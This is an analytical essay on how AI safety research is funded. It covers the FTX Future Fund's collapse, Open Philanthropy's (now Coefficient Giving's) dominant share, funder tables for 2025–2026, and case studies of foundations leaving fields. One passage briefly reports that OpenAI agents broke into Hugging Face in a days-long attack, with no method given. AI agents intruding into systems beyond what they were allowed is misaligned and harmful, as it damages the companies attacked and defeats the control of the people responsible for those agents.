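The pressure on grantees also eased because FTX's other assets had become more valuable. In 2021 the company had invested $500 million in Anthropic, an AI company founded by former OpenAI employees that presents safety research as part of its purpose. The investment was 25 times what the Future Fund had awarded in grants for AI by June 2022. Some tallies of FTX's support for AI safety add the two together, which makes the grants look far larger than they were.

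In 2024 the estate, under its chief executive John J. Ray III, sold about two-thirds of its Anthropic stake for $884 million, according to a New York Times article quoted in Marginal Revolution's *FTX Customers Poised to Recover All Funds Lost in Collapse* (2024). At that price the whole stake was worth about $1.3 billion, more than two and a half times what FTX had paid. ABI noted that the estate had less need to recover money through lawsuits because cryptocurrency prices and the value of the Anthropic stake had risen. By then the estate expected to repay customers what they had lost, but not what they would have gained from the later rise in bitcoin.

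The recovery came two years after the crash, too late to help the AI safety organisations that had planned around Bankman-Fried's money keep their research groups together. The proceeds belonged to FTX's creditors, and Effective Ventures had already paid in full.

### The rescuer had lost money too

Open Philanthropy was the only funder large enough to replace much of the Future Fund's giving. Soon after the collapse, it invited applications from affected grantees in its long-term areas (AI risk, biosecurity and effective altruism community-building). Eligible applicants included people whose grants had never arrived and people who wanted to set FTX money aside to return it. The form was short, and Open Philanthropy prioritized people with urgent needs and strong projects. It guaranteed no funding and said it would judge applications by its usual standard, while taking into account the benefits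 of stability and continuity.

Open Philanthropy would not insure grantees against clawbacks. Some people suggested it should, because the expected cost seemed low and the worry was paralysing some recipients. The counterargument was that the estate's lawyers would have more reason to sue, and less reason to settle cheaply, if they knew a rich foundation would pay. Open Philanthropy also declined Lightcone's request for money to return to creditors, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund gave Lightcone barely enough in 2023 to cover its existing debts.

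The collapse also affected organisations that had never taken FTX money, because it raised the funding bar, the lowest expected value at which a funder will still make a grant. If good applications increase and the budget doesn't, the bar has to rise, and some projects that would have been funded a month earlier are rejected. Open Philanthropy told applicants to expect this. It paused most new commitments in its long-term areas in November 2022 and lifted the pause in January 2023 with a higher bar. It is unclear how many of the projects that lost FTX funding it took on. The number matters less for the field as a whole than it may seem, because with a fixed budget each one it funded left another project without money.

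Open Philanthropy's budget was also under pressure, because the wealth of its main donors, Moskovitz and Tuna, came from Facebook, by then renamed Meta. Meta's shares fell 64% over 2022, from about $336 to about $120. They reached their lowest close of the year on 3 November, eight days before FTX filed for bankruptcy. Shares in Asana, the software company that Moskovitz co-founded and was running at the time, lost about four-fifths of their value over the year. How much of the couple's fortune was in these shares is not public. If half of it was in Meta, that fall alone would have cost them about a third of their wealth.

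The funder stepping in had less money in the same month that the need was greatest, partly because the two main sources of money for AI safety shared some of the same risk. One fortune came from a social network and the other from a crypto exchange, and rising interest rates hurt both technology shares and cryptocurrencies in 2022. Vitalik Buterin and Jed McCaleb, who each gave $1 million to help keep Lightcone open in 2023, were also exposed because both had made their money in cryptocurrency.

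But Moskovitz and Tuna still had a fortune and Bankman-Fried did not, so only they could choose how much to give. The higher bar in early 2023 reflected a judgement about how much to spend, made when nobody knew that Meta's shares would recover. By the end of that year the shares were above their 2021 close, and a donor who could look past one bad year had no financial need to cut grants.

### Did the Future Fund make the swing larger?

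Whether the Future Fund was an amplifier depends on what other donors would have done without it. Suppose they would have given 100 in the year before the fund, 100 in the year it operated and 80 in the year after, when their shares had fallen. The Future Fund gives 25 in its one year. The last column gives *V*, the fraction by which the total varies over the three years.

| | Year before | Fund's year | Year after | Fall in last year | *V* |
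|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No Future Fund | 100 | 100 | 80 | 20% | 10% |
| All of its money is extra | 100 | 125 | 80 | 36% | 18% |
| Half replaces other donors' money, which they keep in cash and spend a year later | 100 | 112.5 | 92.5 | 18% | 8% |
| The same, but they keep it in shares that lose two-thirds of their value | 100 | 112.5 | 84.2 | 25% | 12% |

If the Future Fund's money was all additional, it nearly doubled the swing in AI safety funding. If half of it replaced grants that other funders would have made, and those funders kept their money safe, it slightly reduced the swing, because they had a reserve for the bad year. Crowding out usually counts against a donor, but here it would have made funding steadier. It helps much less if the reserve is in technology shares.

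The fund's own assessment gives some idea of which row is closest. Beckstead and colleagues expected that other funders would largely have paid for the best projects their staff chose, and their experience was consistent with this. But the team would not otherwise have known about most of the opportunities that regrantors funded. Regrantors and the open call accounted for about three-quarters of the AI money, while staff chose $18 million of the $30 million for work on pandemics and other catastrophes. So the fund's AI money was probably mostly additional to what other funders would have given, and its pandemic money less so.

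This evidence is weak because the team was judging its own programme after four months, and a project unknown to the Future Fund might still have been known to someone else. The Long-Term Future Fund, a smaller pooled fund, was already giving similar grants to people starting out in AI safety. Even so, the second and fourth rows are the most plausible for AI safety, and in both the fund was an amplifier. Open Philanthropy's pause also suggests that other donors had not kept much money in reserve for a year like 2023.

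The main danger with the FTX Future Fund was that its budget would go to zero and that the estate would then ask for some of the earlier money back. A calculation that treated the budget as something that goes up and down would have missed this, and in mid-2022 it would have suggested that the fund would steady the field's funding. Suppose a field has one donor with 60% of the money and four others with 10% each, and each donor's giving varies independently by 40%. The field's total then varies by 25%. A new, independent donor who adds a quarter to the field's money lowers that to 22%, because the largest donor matters less. On those figures, anyone worried about concentration should have welcomed Bankman-Fried.

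Still, a year of extra money can pay for things that last, and Lighthaven is the best example. Habryka thinks nobody would have risked funding it without the optimism FTX created, but that in hindsight it was worth building. It took in about $1.8 million in 2024, against the $1 million he had projected, and he expected it to break even in 2025. The regrantors also paid for people to change careers, which can have a lasting benefit if they stay in the field. Braden Leach, a law student, had a law firm offer that was about to expire when the Future Fund approved a grant within 24 hours for him to work on biosecurity policy.

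Lightcone's finances also show the damage. It owes $1 million a year in interest on Lighthaven's mortgage. Late in 2024 it had about $200,000 in the bank, had deferred that year's payment and was asking the public for $3 million to get through the next 12 months. Habryka also believes that the collapse reduced activity on practically everything connected with effective altruism, a loss that better funding would not have prevented. The money from FTX had belonged to its customers, who never agreed to pay for any of this.

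The value of the extra year therefore depends largely on what each grant funded. The fund gave up to $250,000 for AI Impacts, a research group, to repeat a survey of AI researchers, and $50,000 in prizes for a contest in detecting hidden behaviour in neural networks. The results of projects like these remain after the money ends, but a three-year salary or a larger office leaves a continuing commitment. If the team had known it had only nine months, it could have favoured surveys, prizes and training. Instead, it believed it was starting something much larger and encouraged its grantees to believe so too.

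## One funder with most of the money: Open Philanthropy in AI safety

After FTX failed, AI safety had one large funder left. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, made its first grants for work on AI risk in 2015. It supplied roughly 70% of what the main philanthropic funders gave to the field in 2025, and it expects to commit more than $1 billion in 2026. Its share is so large that the field's funding is about as steady as its own giving, so its record matters most.

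### The grants year by year

Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz started small, giving $1 million about a decade ago to the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI risk, according to Forbes India. In 2017 their foundation gave $30 million to OpenAI's nonprofit. *An overview of the AI safety funding situation* cites a Centre for Effective Altruism estimate of $9 million for the whole field that year, which must have left out most of the OpenAI grant. For 2019 the overview cites about $40 million from all effective altruist funders, a figure the careers organisation 80,000 Hours worked out from Open Philanthropy's grants database. For 2023 it puts Open Philanthropy alone at about $46 million. Annual totals fluctuate because Open Philanthropy often made one large grant to cover several years, such as $11 million over five years for a research centre at Berkeley in 2021.

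Three sources count the funder's AI safety spending from 2024 onward in different ways. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) gives the total for technical research. Its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) also includes security and fieldbuilding, which means training and supporting people who want to enter the field. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) totals the public grants from the two Coefficient funds that pay for AI work.

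| What the figure covers | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical research | $46 million | $157 million | – |
| Technical research, security and fieldbuilding | $168 million | $351 million | over $1 billion expected |
| Public grants of both funds | – | $409 million | $287 million by autumn |

The second row seems to leave out AI policy, which has its own team. The third row includes a fund for catastrophic risks in general, so some of its $409 million probably went to other subjects. But it also omits every grant that Coefficient has not published, so the real total for 2025 could well be higher.

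The public database also runs months late. It listed $287 million for 2026 when Coefficient had already reported committing $352 million in August alone. The $160 million that Coefficient promised in July to Resolution, a new nonprofit for alignment research, was still missing on 1 November. These delays can make funding appear to fall over time when it has not. *Historical EA funding data* (Jacco, 2025) first concluded that effective altruist giving had fallen steadily since FTX. A reader pointed out that the database might be missing half of Open Philanthropy's 2025 grants for catastrophic risks. The decline disappeared when the data included unpublished grants and more funders.

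### Did the money follow attention?

AI risk became a political subject soon after OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. In 2023 the British government held a summit on AI safety and the White House issued an executive order on AI. Open Philanthropy had by then been funding the field for seven years. Its chief executive, Alexander Berger, wrote in *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025* (2025) that it started "when few other philanthropists were focused on these issues".

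Open Philanthropy did not sharply increase its AI safety funding when ChatGPT brought new attention to the field. It was still pausing new commitments after FTX's collapse. Its available assets had fallen by half and later recovered half of the loss, according to Open Philanthropy's *Our Progress in 2023 and Plans for 2024* (2024). In 2024, two years after ChatGPT appeared, it committed only about $50 million to technical research. Berger called that too slow and attributed it to trouble hiring senior staff and disappointment with the results of earlier technical grants.

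By then political interest was falling. The governor of California vetoed an AI safety bill in 2024, and the French government sidelined the subject at its summit in early 2025. Open Philanthropy more than doubled its spending that year. If politicians had controlled most of the money, spending would probably have fallen. This is the best evidence in the series that Open Philanthropy steadied funding.

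The growth in 2026 also began before the latest shock. In March, Berger warned that AI giving might not increase dramatically, because staff would be busy helping to start new organisations. By May, Luke Muehlhauser, who leads one of Coefficient's AI teams, expected about $1 billion for AI from Good Ventures alone. He gave the figure in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* (2026), and Manifund's table takes its $1 billion from that post. The plan was already two months old in July, when OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in an attack that lasted several days. Coefficient then committed as much in August as in the whole of 2025.

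The break-in may have sped up some of those grants. But Coefficient Giving gave other reasons in September: fast progress in AI, the revenue of AI companies, and a wave of new philanthropic money that it wants the field to be ready for. Its account mentions the break-in only because a grantee's chief scientist had helped investigate it.

Funding seems to have followed AI progress as grantmakers saw it, some way ahead of press coverage. Muehlhauser began his post with Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that could find and exploit flaws in every major operating system. Berger wrote in March that he had expected progress to slow each year and had been wrong. He added in a footnote that projecting recent progress forward is "exactly the sort of extrapolative expectations dynamic that can drive bubbles". A funder that watches capabilities moves earlier than one that watches the press, but it might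 also cut back sharply if progress stalled.

Research attention inside the field doesn't match the money either. *A Genealogy of AI Safety* compares grants with publications and finds that the two almost never coincide. Its most striking example is interpretability, the study of how neural networks work inside, which received about $1 million in grants and 37 times the scientific attention expected for that amount. The $1 million figure is hard to believe and probably omits general support to organisations that do this research among other things.

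### Who else gives

Manifund's table covers 13 funders, and many of its numbers are best guesses from public information. Those below are in millions of dollars.

| Funder | 2025 | Expected 2026 | Basis of the 2026 figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 409 | 1,000 | Muehlhauser's post |
| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | 250 | Estimate; no list of grants published by 1 November |
| Longview Philanthropy | 60 | 200 | Target on a hiring page since removed |
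| Macroscopic | 30 | 100 | "Up to" $100 million, for all its causes |
| Astralis Foundation | – | 100 | Target; over $60 million raised by August |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 35 | 64 | Recommendations of the main round |
| Lightcone Commons | 0 | 45 | Expected total of its first round |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | 15 | 40 | Private communication |
| Schmidt Sciences | 10 | 20 | Estimate |
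| BlueDot Impact | 0 | 11 | Grants so far, extended to a full year |
| GTR AI Safety Fund | – | 10 | Part of a pledge of €50 million |
| Manifund | 6 | 8 | Donations so far, extended to a full year |
| Transformative AI Fund | 1 | 4 | Mostly money left by the Long-Term Future Fund, its predecessor |
| Total | 566 | 1,852 | |

The OpenAI Foundation is a nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI. Macroscopic is Swiss, and Astralis is a British and Swedish fund with more than a dozen donors. Lightcone Commons is Oliver Habryka's attempt to run several donors' grant rounds faster.

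On these figures, Coefficient's share falls from 72% in 2025 to an expected 54% in 2026. Using Coefficient's own figure of $351 million instead of $409 million makes the 2025 share 69%. The sum of squared shares, which measures concentration, falls from 0.54 to 0.33. Two equal funders would give 0.5 and three would give 0.33, so funding in 2025 was slightly more concentrated than with two equal funders, and in 2026 it is expected to be about as concentrated as with three. If every funder's budget varied independently by 40%, the field's total would vary by 29% with the 2025 shares and 23% with the expected 2026 shares.

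Part of the improvement may not be real. Dustin Moskovitz, whose fortune is behind Coefficient, joined Jaan Tallinn in funding the Survival and Flourishing Fund's main round in 2026 and supplied $29 million of its $63 million. Tallinn supplied the other $34 million, the same amount the fund recommended in 2025, so the fund's growth came from Moskovitz. Moskovitz also planned to put about $5 million into the first round of Lightcone Commons. When the expected money is counted by donor, the largest donor has 56% and the sum of squared shares is 0.35.

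The smaller funders' plans are also less certain than Coefficient's. If the OpenAI Foundation's money arrives after 2026 and Longview moves only $75 million, the amount it directed across all its causes in 2025, Coefficient's share would be 68%, almost unchanged from the year before.

The table excludes governments and companies. *A Genealogy of AI Safety* finds that government money for the field overtook philanthropy around 2023, so Coefficient's share of all spending must be well below these percentages. Research nonprofits still seem to depend mainly on donors. FAR.AI, one of the larger ones, received over $30 million in commitments in 2025, and none of the five principal supporters it named in *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) was a government agency.

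Donors who were in the field before ChatGPT gave about 95% of the 2025 total. The summer edition of the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) reports that, apart from the OpenAI Foundation, AI's prominence had not yet brought in much money from new donors. Some who arrived with the attention of 2023 have not lasted as funders. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI companies, set up a fund of just over $10 million in October 2023, named its latest grantees in December 2025 and appears to be winding down. Jed McCaleb's Navigation Fund announced $20 million a year for AI safety, but the money seems never to have come. JueYan Zhang's Tactical Opportunities Fund, which also dates from 2023, keeps growing. The German investor Jan Beckers pledged €50 million in September 2026, spread over three to seven years.

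Total funding can also rise in a bad year for people who need small grants. The Long-Term Future Fund gave $5–6 million a year until 2024 and only $1.2 million in 2025. It made 20 grants that year, down from 100 to 200 a year. BlueDot Impact, which runs courses in AI safety, has since filled much of the gap with more than 1,200 grants, nearly all of them in 2026. BlueDot received $25.6 million from Coefficient.

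### How one funder's decisions reach everyone

Every funder has a funding bar, but Coefficient's applies to most of the money in AI safety. Muehlhauser listed reasons why an organisation that Coefficient rates highly may still be short of money. It may want money from other funders, who have less to give. It may have good uses for more money that still fall below the bar. It may have found good uses for more money soon after its last grant, when Coefficient's staff had no time to reassess it. Or it may still be waiting for Coefficient to review its request. In the last two cases, the shortage comes from Coefficient's limited staff time, and the organisation's work could be excellent.

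The bar can also change a lot in a year. In global health, Coefficient required each dollar to do as much good as giving $2,000 to someone earning $50,000 a year in the United States. It halved that to $1,000 in 2026, according to *Coefficient Giving just gave GiveWell USD1 billion* (2026). A change of that size in AI safety would make many projects fundable or unfundable at once, and rejected projects would have few other funders to turn to.

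A shortage of staff has unintentionally smoothed Coefficient's funding. Muehlhauser wrote that when Coefficient hires one grantmaker fewer, millions of dollars "will just sit in an account for another year", so a rise in the donors' wealth reaches grantees slowly. In 2026 Coefficient set out to remove the delay. A typical grant now needs approval from one person besides its investigator, and staff approved $10 million for a mathematicians' institute 12 days after the first conversation. Grantees are glad of the speed, but a bad year or a change of mind at Coefficient can now affect them sooner too.

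Very large grants distort the yearly totals. Coefficient is giving $68 million over three years to Epoch AI, which tracks progress in AI, and more than $70 million over two years to Redwood Research, a technical laboratory. These grants add about $138 million to one year's total if they are counted when Coefficient commits them, but the two organisations will spend closer to $58 million a year. Most of Coefficient's grants above $20 million for catastrophic risks date from 2026. If it committed half as much in 2027, the cut would certainly affect new applicants but might hardly affect these grantees. Several of the large grants could run out within about a year of one another, starting in 2028.

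Evidence on how smaller donors react to the largest funder is thin and mixed. Some donors take its advice. In 2024 Open Philanthropy gave dozens of partner donors recommendations for grants worth tens of millions of dollars, and Muehlhauser says that Coefficient now advises dozens of AI safety funders, some with billions to give. The sum of squared shares counts each of them as a separate funder. But if they all rely on the same grantmakers, their budgets can rise and fall with Coefficient's even when their fortunes are unrelated.

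Other donors look for what Open Philanthropy won't fund. Scott Alexander told readers of his blog, Astral Codex Ten, that the billionaires had most of the obvious things covered, and suggested giving to political candidates and partisan groups that can't accept some institutional money. This is sensible advice for a small donor, but if enough people follow it, Open Philanthropy's grantees will have no other donors to turn to in a bad year.

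Small donors can also be the first to fund an organisation. In August 2023, four people with budgets from Manifund gave $143,000 to start Timaeus, a research group. Timaeus later merged with Resolution, which won the $160 million from Coefficient, according to Manifund's *Regranting in 2026* (2026). That grant is more than a thousand times the size of the first, so donors of this kind can start an organisation but could not rescue it.

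It is hard to imagine another funder replacing Coefficient for its largest grantees. Redwood will receive at least $35 million a year from Coefficient, more than Tallinn gave in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's entire main round. Only four other funders in the table expect to give at least $100 million in 2026. One of them is the OpenAI Foundation, and Redwood's chief scientist helped investigate the attack by OpenAI's agents.

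### Patient money or a single point of failure

Berger defends the lead funder by arguing that the effects of early grants grow over time. In 2019 Open Philanthropy gave $250,000 to a summer programme that some students were running as a side project, a grant that Berger recalls "felt highly speculative at the time". The first cohort had five fellows and no permanent full-time staff. The programme, now called MATS, trains several cohorts of around 100 people a year, and it reports that over 80% of its alumni work full-time in AI safety and security. Tuna's argument is about companies' incentives. In a talk quoted by Observer, she said that companies have strong reasons to make AI powerful but no comparable reasons to make sure it is deployed safely.

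Open Philanthropy also nearly doubled its annual giving across all causes, to more than $750 million, over the two years in which its assets fell by half and then partly recovered. A foundation that paid out a fixed 5% of its endowment each year would have cut its giving.

Most of this evidence comes from the funder and its grantees, so it calls for some caution. MATS was picked as an example after it had succeeded. In 2019 the Long-Term Future Fund was already two years old and the Survival and Flourishing Fund was starting, so $250,000 might have come from another funder. The larger sums would have been harder to replace, because nobody else was offering tens of millions of dollars a year. Not all of these larger grants look wise now, and one reader of Muehlhauser's post called the OpenAI grant "fairly terrible with the benefit of hindsight".

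The best evidence for the opposite case comes from 2024. Ajeya Cotra, who had managed Open Philanthropy's technical grants, moved to other work. The organisation searched for a senior outsider to replace her but failed to find one, and Peter Favaloro took over late in the year. The difficulty of filling this job helped to hold back the field's largest source of money for technical research in the second year after ChatGPT. Nobody at Open Philanthropy was clearly responsible for information security either, though the organisation had recognised its importance early. If the field had had five funders of similar size, some of the others would probably have been hiring successfully.

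Alexander pressed a related point on Muehlhauser: "I can name right now five organizations that can absorb an extra $10 million". He said the Survival and Flourishing Fund hires people for a month or two to move millions to groups like these, using common-sense judgement. He argued that either this works and Coefficient could do the same, or it does harm and the fund should stop.

Muehlhauser answered that most of his new staff would do slower work, such as spotting gaps in the field and recruiting founders to fill them. He also knew things about some of the fund's grantees that made him less keen on them. He may well be right about individual grants, but his answer also confirms the worry about dominance, because organisations that Coefficient admires do wait months for it to act.

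Still, the failure of 2024 was a missed opportunity, and no grantee lost money it already had. The next year, Open Philanthropy more than tripled its spending on technical research, through more than 200 grants. Its record up to 2025 supports calling it a stabilizer, because it started early, gave more while politicians lost interest, and cut its giving only briefly when its assets fell. Coefficient expects to give about 2.4 times as much in 2026 as in 2025, while the other funders together expect to give more than five times as much, so its slower growth makes the field's total growth less steep. But 2026 is harder to judge because all the funders are expanding at once, and no one has yet seen what Coefficient does when it wants to spend less on AI.

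### More donors and new organisations

Open Philanthropy worked almost entirely with Good Ventures' money for its first decade. Other donors supplied about 15% of the money it raised or directed in 2024 and roughly a fifth, more than $200 million, in 2025. It changed its name to show that it serves many donors. Its best-known shared funds support causes other than AI, such as reducing lead poisoning and speeding up economic growth. For AI, it mostly advises donors privately, and its public database generally omits their grants.

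Moskovitz's money has meanwhile started to go into rounds at the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Lightcone Commons where outside evaluators make the recommendations. This gives projects that Coefficient rejects another chance at funding, but that funding still depends on Moskovitz's wealth. If many donors follow Coefficient's advice, by contrast, the field can survive a fall in his wealth but stays exposed to Coefficient's mistakes.

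Coefficient's other response is to create more organisations. Since September 2026, Coefficient Giving's *Project Tailwind* (2026) has invited founders to start ambitious AI safety initiatives. Founders can get between $200,000 and $2 million to develop an idea, up to $20 million to build an organisation, and $200 million or more to expand one. Coefficient hopes that many of them will come from leading AI companies. Berger gave the reasoning in the March letter, writing that a new organisation takes far more staff time per dollar at first but can absorb much more money later. Coefficient argues that because hiring takes time, a dollar today is worth more than a dollar in two years.

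If the expected wave of new donors arrives, Tailwind will have given them more organisations to fund, and prices and salaries should rise less than they otherwise would. Coefficient says it is unclear how much money will come and when. If little does, Coefficient will have to renew the new organisations' funding alone or let them close. Twenty grants of $10 million would total $200 million, as much as Longview's whole target for 2026.

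The FTX Future Fund also urged grantees to grow based on money it expected to have. Good Ventures is in a much better position, because it held about $10 billion in late 2025 and Moskovitz personally had another $11 billion. But AI safety has to share that money with other causes. In July 2026, Coefficient gave $1 billion to GiveWell, which recommends global health charities. If AI safety and global health each received $1 billion a year, Good Ventures' $10 billion would last five years without investment returns or new gifts.

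## When a main funder chooses to leave

A main funder can leave a field for reasons other than running out of money, as these three cases show. Among large American endowed foundations, the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation closed its biosecurity programme in 2010, and the MacArthur Foundation left nuclear security at the end of 2023. In 2024, Good Ventures stopped funding several areas that Open Philanthropy had supported.

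A planned exit usually starts with a review, in which staff or outside evaluators ask whether a programme is meeting its goals. The board then decides that the money or the staff would do more elsewhere. The foundation tells its grantees, then the public, and sets an end date. It may also make tie-off grants, which are final grants meant to ease the loss of funding. After the last payment, other funders may or may not fill the gap.

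If the departing funder supplied a share *s* of the field's money and others replace a fraction *f* of it, the field's total falls by *s*(1 − *f*). To replace all of it, the remaining funders would have to raise their own giving by *s*/(1 − *s*). They would have to give a third more if the departing funder supplied a quarter of the money, and twice as much if it supplied half. If it supplied 70%, roughly Open Philanthropy's share in AI safety in 2025, they would have to more than triple their giving. Notice and tie-off grants don't change this arithmetic, because they keep organisations alive while fundraisers look for replacements but don't create new donors.

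### Sloan and biosecurity

The Sloan Foundation started its biosecurity programme in 2000, before the anthrax attacks of 2001 made bioterrorism a national worry, and spent $44.1 million on it over ten years. It paid for a research centre at the University of Pittsburgh Medical Center that is now the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security. It also paid for Interpol's training of police forces and for a National Academies report on biological research that terrorists could misuse.

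Sloan's share of the private money is uncertain because nobody seems to have counted the total. Carnegie Corporation, a New York foundation, also made biosecurity grants in that decade. Its review of those grants (Carnegie Corporation, 2009) expresses pride in a "legacy" that others had taken up. This reads like a farewell, and if it was one, two private funders left within about a year of each other. It is also unclear how much warning Sloan's grantees had.

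The next large private funder took years to arrive. GiveWell's *Paula Olsiewski, Program Director, Alfred P. Sloan Foundation* (2013) records a July 2013 interview with Sloan's programme director, which was part of a preliminary investigation of biosecurity by GiveWell, the charity evaluator from which Open Philanthropy later grew. By then the field had gone at least two and a half years without a large private funder, and the gap was probably longer, because large grants come some time after a preliminary investigation. The successor eventually became much bigger than Sloan. Coefficient Giving's *Biosecurity & Pandemic Preparedness* gives a total of more than $260 million, about six times what Sloan spent.

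US government funding for biodefence rose by more than 2,000% between 2000 and 2010, so biosecurity as a whole was not short of money. Sloan credits its own programme with this increase, though the anthrax attacks are a more likely cause. But the gap in private funding came between the research money that followed SARS and the money that followed MERS, when coronavirus researchers were also losing government grants. Sloan could not have kept their laboratories open on $4.4 million a year, but it could have kept paying people to argue for funding them.

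### MacArthur and nuclear security

MacArthur's exit is much better documented. The foundation made nearly 2,000 nuclear grants worth roughly $550 million over four decades, according to its *Four Decades in Pursuit of a More Peaceful World*. Toma (2022), in *The Changing Landscape of Nuclear Security Philanthropy*, put its giving between 2014 and 2020 at about $15 million a year and all private funding for nuclear issues at about $47 million, which makes MacArthur's share 32%. Politico (2021) reported a higher share, between 40% and 55%. Much of the difference probably comes from differing estimates of total private funding. Carnegie Corporation cites a survey that found $37 million of private nuclear grants in 2018, and $15 million is 40% of that.

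From 2014, MacArthur concentrated on a few time-limited programmes it called Big Bets. The nuclear one aimed to halt the production of new material for bombs. Evaluators found no "clear line of sight" to its goals in the time available, and at the end of 2020 the foundation decided to leave the field. In February 2021 it told grantees that funding would end in 2023, giving them nearly three years' notice. Even so, John Tierney of the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation said in Inside Philanthropy's *MacArthur's Big Bets Are Winding Down* that he doubted anybody he knew in the field had expected the news.

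Grantees also disputed the reasoning. Daryl Kimball of the Arms Control Association pointed out that people had been working to end the production of bomb material since the 1960s, and that five to ten years was never going to be enough. Tierney noted that the number of nuclear weapons in the world had fallen from over 70,000 to fewer than 15,000 since the Reagan administration. Judging a programme by whether it will reach its goal by a deadline tends to count against work like this, where progress is slow.

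MacArthur then spent about $30 million over three years on what it called a capstone. This was already a third less per year than it had been giving, and only part of it was tie-off money in the usual sense. MacArthur Foundation's *Nuclear Challenges Capstone Evaluation and Learning Synthesis* (2024) covers grants of nearly $26 million:

| Purpose | Grantees | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Flexible support for established organisations | 10 | $12.8 million |
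| Bringing new people into the field | 13 | $5.5 million |
| New research on deterrence | 5 | $4.3 million |
| Security risks of expanding nuclear power | 5 | $3.1 million |

So half the money went to starting things. A few grantees told the evaluators that women and people of colour who had recently entered the field were the first to leave it, because of limited funding and poor working conditions. A foundation that is leaving a field is badly placed to recruit newcomers, since it won't be there to fund them later.

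The flexible grants did better. All ten organisations used the time to look for other donors, and nearly half found some replacement money before the capstone ended, though most still worried about carrying on as before. *Hard Choices and Inspiring Creativity*, by Chang, Kalionzes and Schlater, reported that one grantee used its award to get matching money from an individual donor, and another proposed to turn its last grant into an endowment for a fellowship. How much an organisation suffered depended on how much it had relied on MacArthur. Tierney's organisation expected to adjust, but Politico reported that Harvard's Project on Managing the Atom had been getting more than half its funding from the foundation.

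The main new funder was Longview Philanthropy, which hired Carl Robichaud, who had run Carnegie's nuclear grants, and expected to give around $10 million a year. Toma therefore forecast a gap of about $5 million a year from 2024, or 11% of the field's private money. The sums announced since then look smaller. Axios' *Carnegie consortium commits $10.2 million to decipher nuke risks* (2025) reported that Carnegie, Longview and two other funders launched a consortium in April 2025 with $10.2 million to spend over two years. If all of that was new money, and the only new money, the field's total would still be 21% lower than before. Some of it probably wasn't new, since Carnegie was already in the field, but Longview may be giving a good deal outside the consortium. Carnegie Corporation now calls itself the largest remaining philanthropic funder of this work. It has given just over $160 million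 in four decades, less than a third of MacArthur's total.

MacArthur decided to leave while Covid-19 had most of the world's attention. In February 2022 Russia invaded Ukraine, and its government made nuclear threats. MacArthur made its final grant decisions that June, according to MacArthur Foundation's *A Year of Critical Work and Tough Calls*. The largest private funder withdrew on the timetable it had fixed a year before the invasion, although one would expect such a shock to increase funding.

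### Good Ventures in 2024

The third exit was small for the funder. On 14 June 2024, Berger (2024) reported in *An update from Good Ventures* that Good Ventures, Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz's foundation, would leave "a handful of sub-causes". Good Ventures said these made up less than 5% of its annual grantmaking and less than 10% of any one focus area. Open Philanthropy had been giving a little over $750 million a year, so the cut was probably worth less than $40 million.

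Good Ventures did not publish a list of the subjects it stopped funding, so readers had to piece one together. The list included the welfare of wild animals and of invertebrates such as farmed shrimp, research on digital minds (whether AI systems could have experiences or interests that matter morally), and work on building the "rationality" community, which grew up around the forum LessWrong. Nobody has published Good Ventures' share of the money for these subjects, but it was probably high, since hardly any other large donor pays for them.

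Good Ventures said it had added many new areas in a short time, which had "stretched us too thin", and that its leaders wanted to concentrate on work they were more convinced by and had time to engage with. Good Ventures made the decision, not the staff of Open Philanthropy. Moskovitz gave further reasons in the comments on *An update from Good Ventures*. He said controversial grants caused stress and used up energy and political influence, which he found scarcer than money. He also thought digital minds research encouraged people to see worries about AI as science fiction about conscious machines. He objected when commenters reduced all this to public relations.

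Some suggested that Moskovitz set up an independent endowment so that he would no longer have to answer for each grant. He said he had once proposed this, and his team had told him it was naive. In 2019 he and Tuna had funded a group that later supported Chesa Boudin, San Francisco's controversial district attorney, through work unrelated to their grant. People in the city blamed them for Boudin anyway, though Moskovitz had not voted for him. An endowed foundation with a professional staff can absorb this kind of blame as an institution, but a living donor is blamed personally, which gives him a reason to cut grants his own advisers recommend even when his fortune is intact.

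Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs LessWrong, lost its Open Philanthropy money in two steps. In 2023 it received $2.96 million over two years, including a $370,000 "exit grant" for its work other than LessWrong and new projects, according to Open Philanthropy's *Lightcone Infrastructure General Support* (2023). The 2024 decision ruled out renewing the rest. Oliver Habryka, Lightcone's head, replied in the comments that the new policy was closer to a blacklist of associations and methods than to a shorter list of priorities. He believed that most of Open Philanthropy's AI staff still thought LessWrong worth funding. Moskovitz partly agreed. He said he had used broad strokes because he couldn't know every grantee, and that he would rather "leave potential value on the table" than stay responsible for that community.

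Habryka also complained about the years before the exit. He had worked on grant rounds intended to attract more donors, and says that Open Philanthropy declined to pay for them and discouraged him from continuing. Moskovitz was sorry to hear it and accepted "a good deal of responsibility" for the lost time. He recalled that FTX's arrival had felt like the start of a field with several large funders. If Habryka is right, the dominant funder had helped keep *f* low before it left. In December 2025 Lightcone was still about $2 million short for the coming year, and habryka (2025), in *Toss a bitcoin to your Lightcone*, blamed "political or institutional constraints" on its former funders.

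Other grantees found partial replacements. Good Ventures had paid for much of the work on invertebrates and wild animals at Rethink Priorities, a research nonprofit. Jed McCaleb's Navigation Fund agreed to support the insect research through 2026, according to a reply in *Has your organisation lost funding due to the Good Ventures*, but the other animal projects had no secure funding. Work on digital minds had raised some money but no long-term funding.

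On 1 October 2025 Good Ventures partly reversed its decision. It would again consider grants for research on digital minds, along with more AI policy work from the political right and a few smaller areas. The digital minds gap had lasted more than 15 months. The reversal did not cover wild animals or invertebrates.

### How an exit differs from a collapse

A planned exit harms grantees less than the end of the FTX Future Fund did. Nobody demands money back, and a grantee with two years of funding left can look for donors, shrink slowly or merge. Even with the short notice in 2024, Lightcone still had time left on its grant. A solvent donor can also come back, as Good Ventures did.

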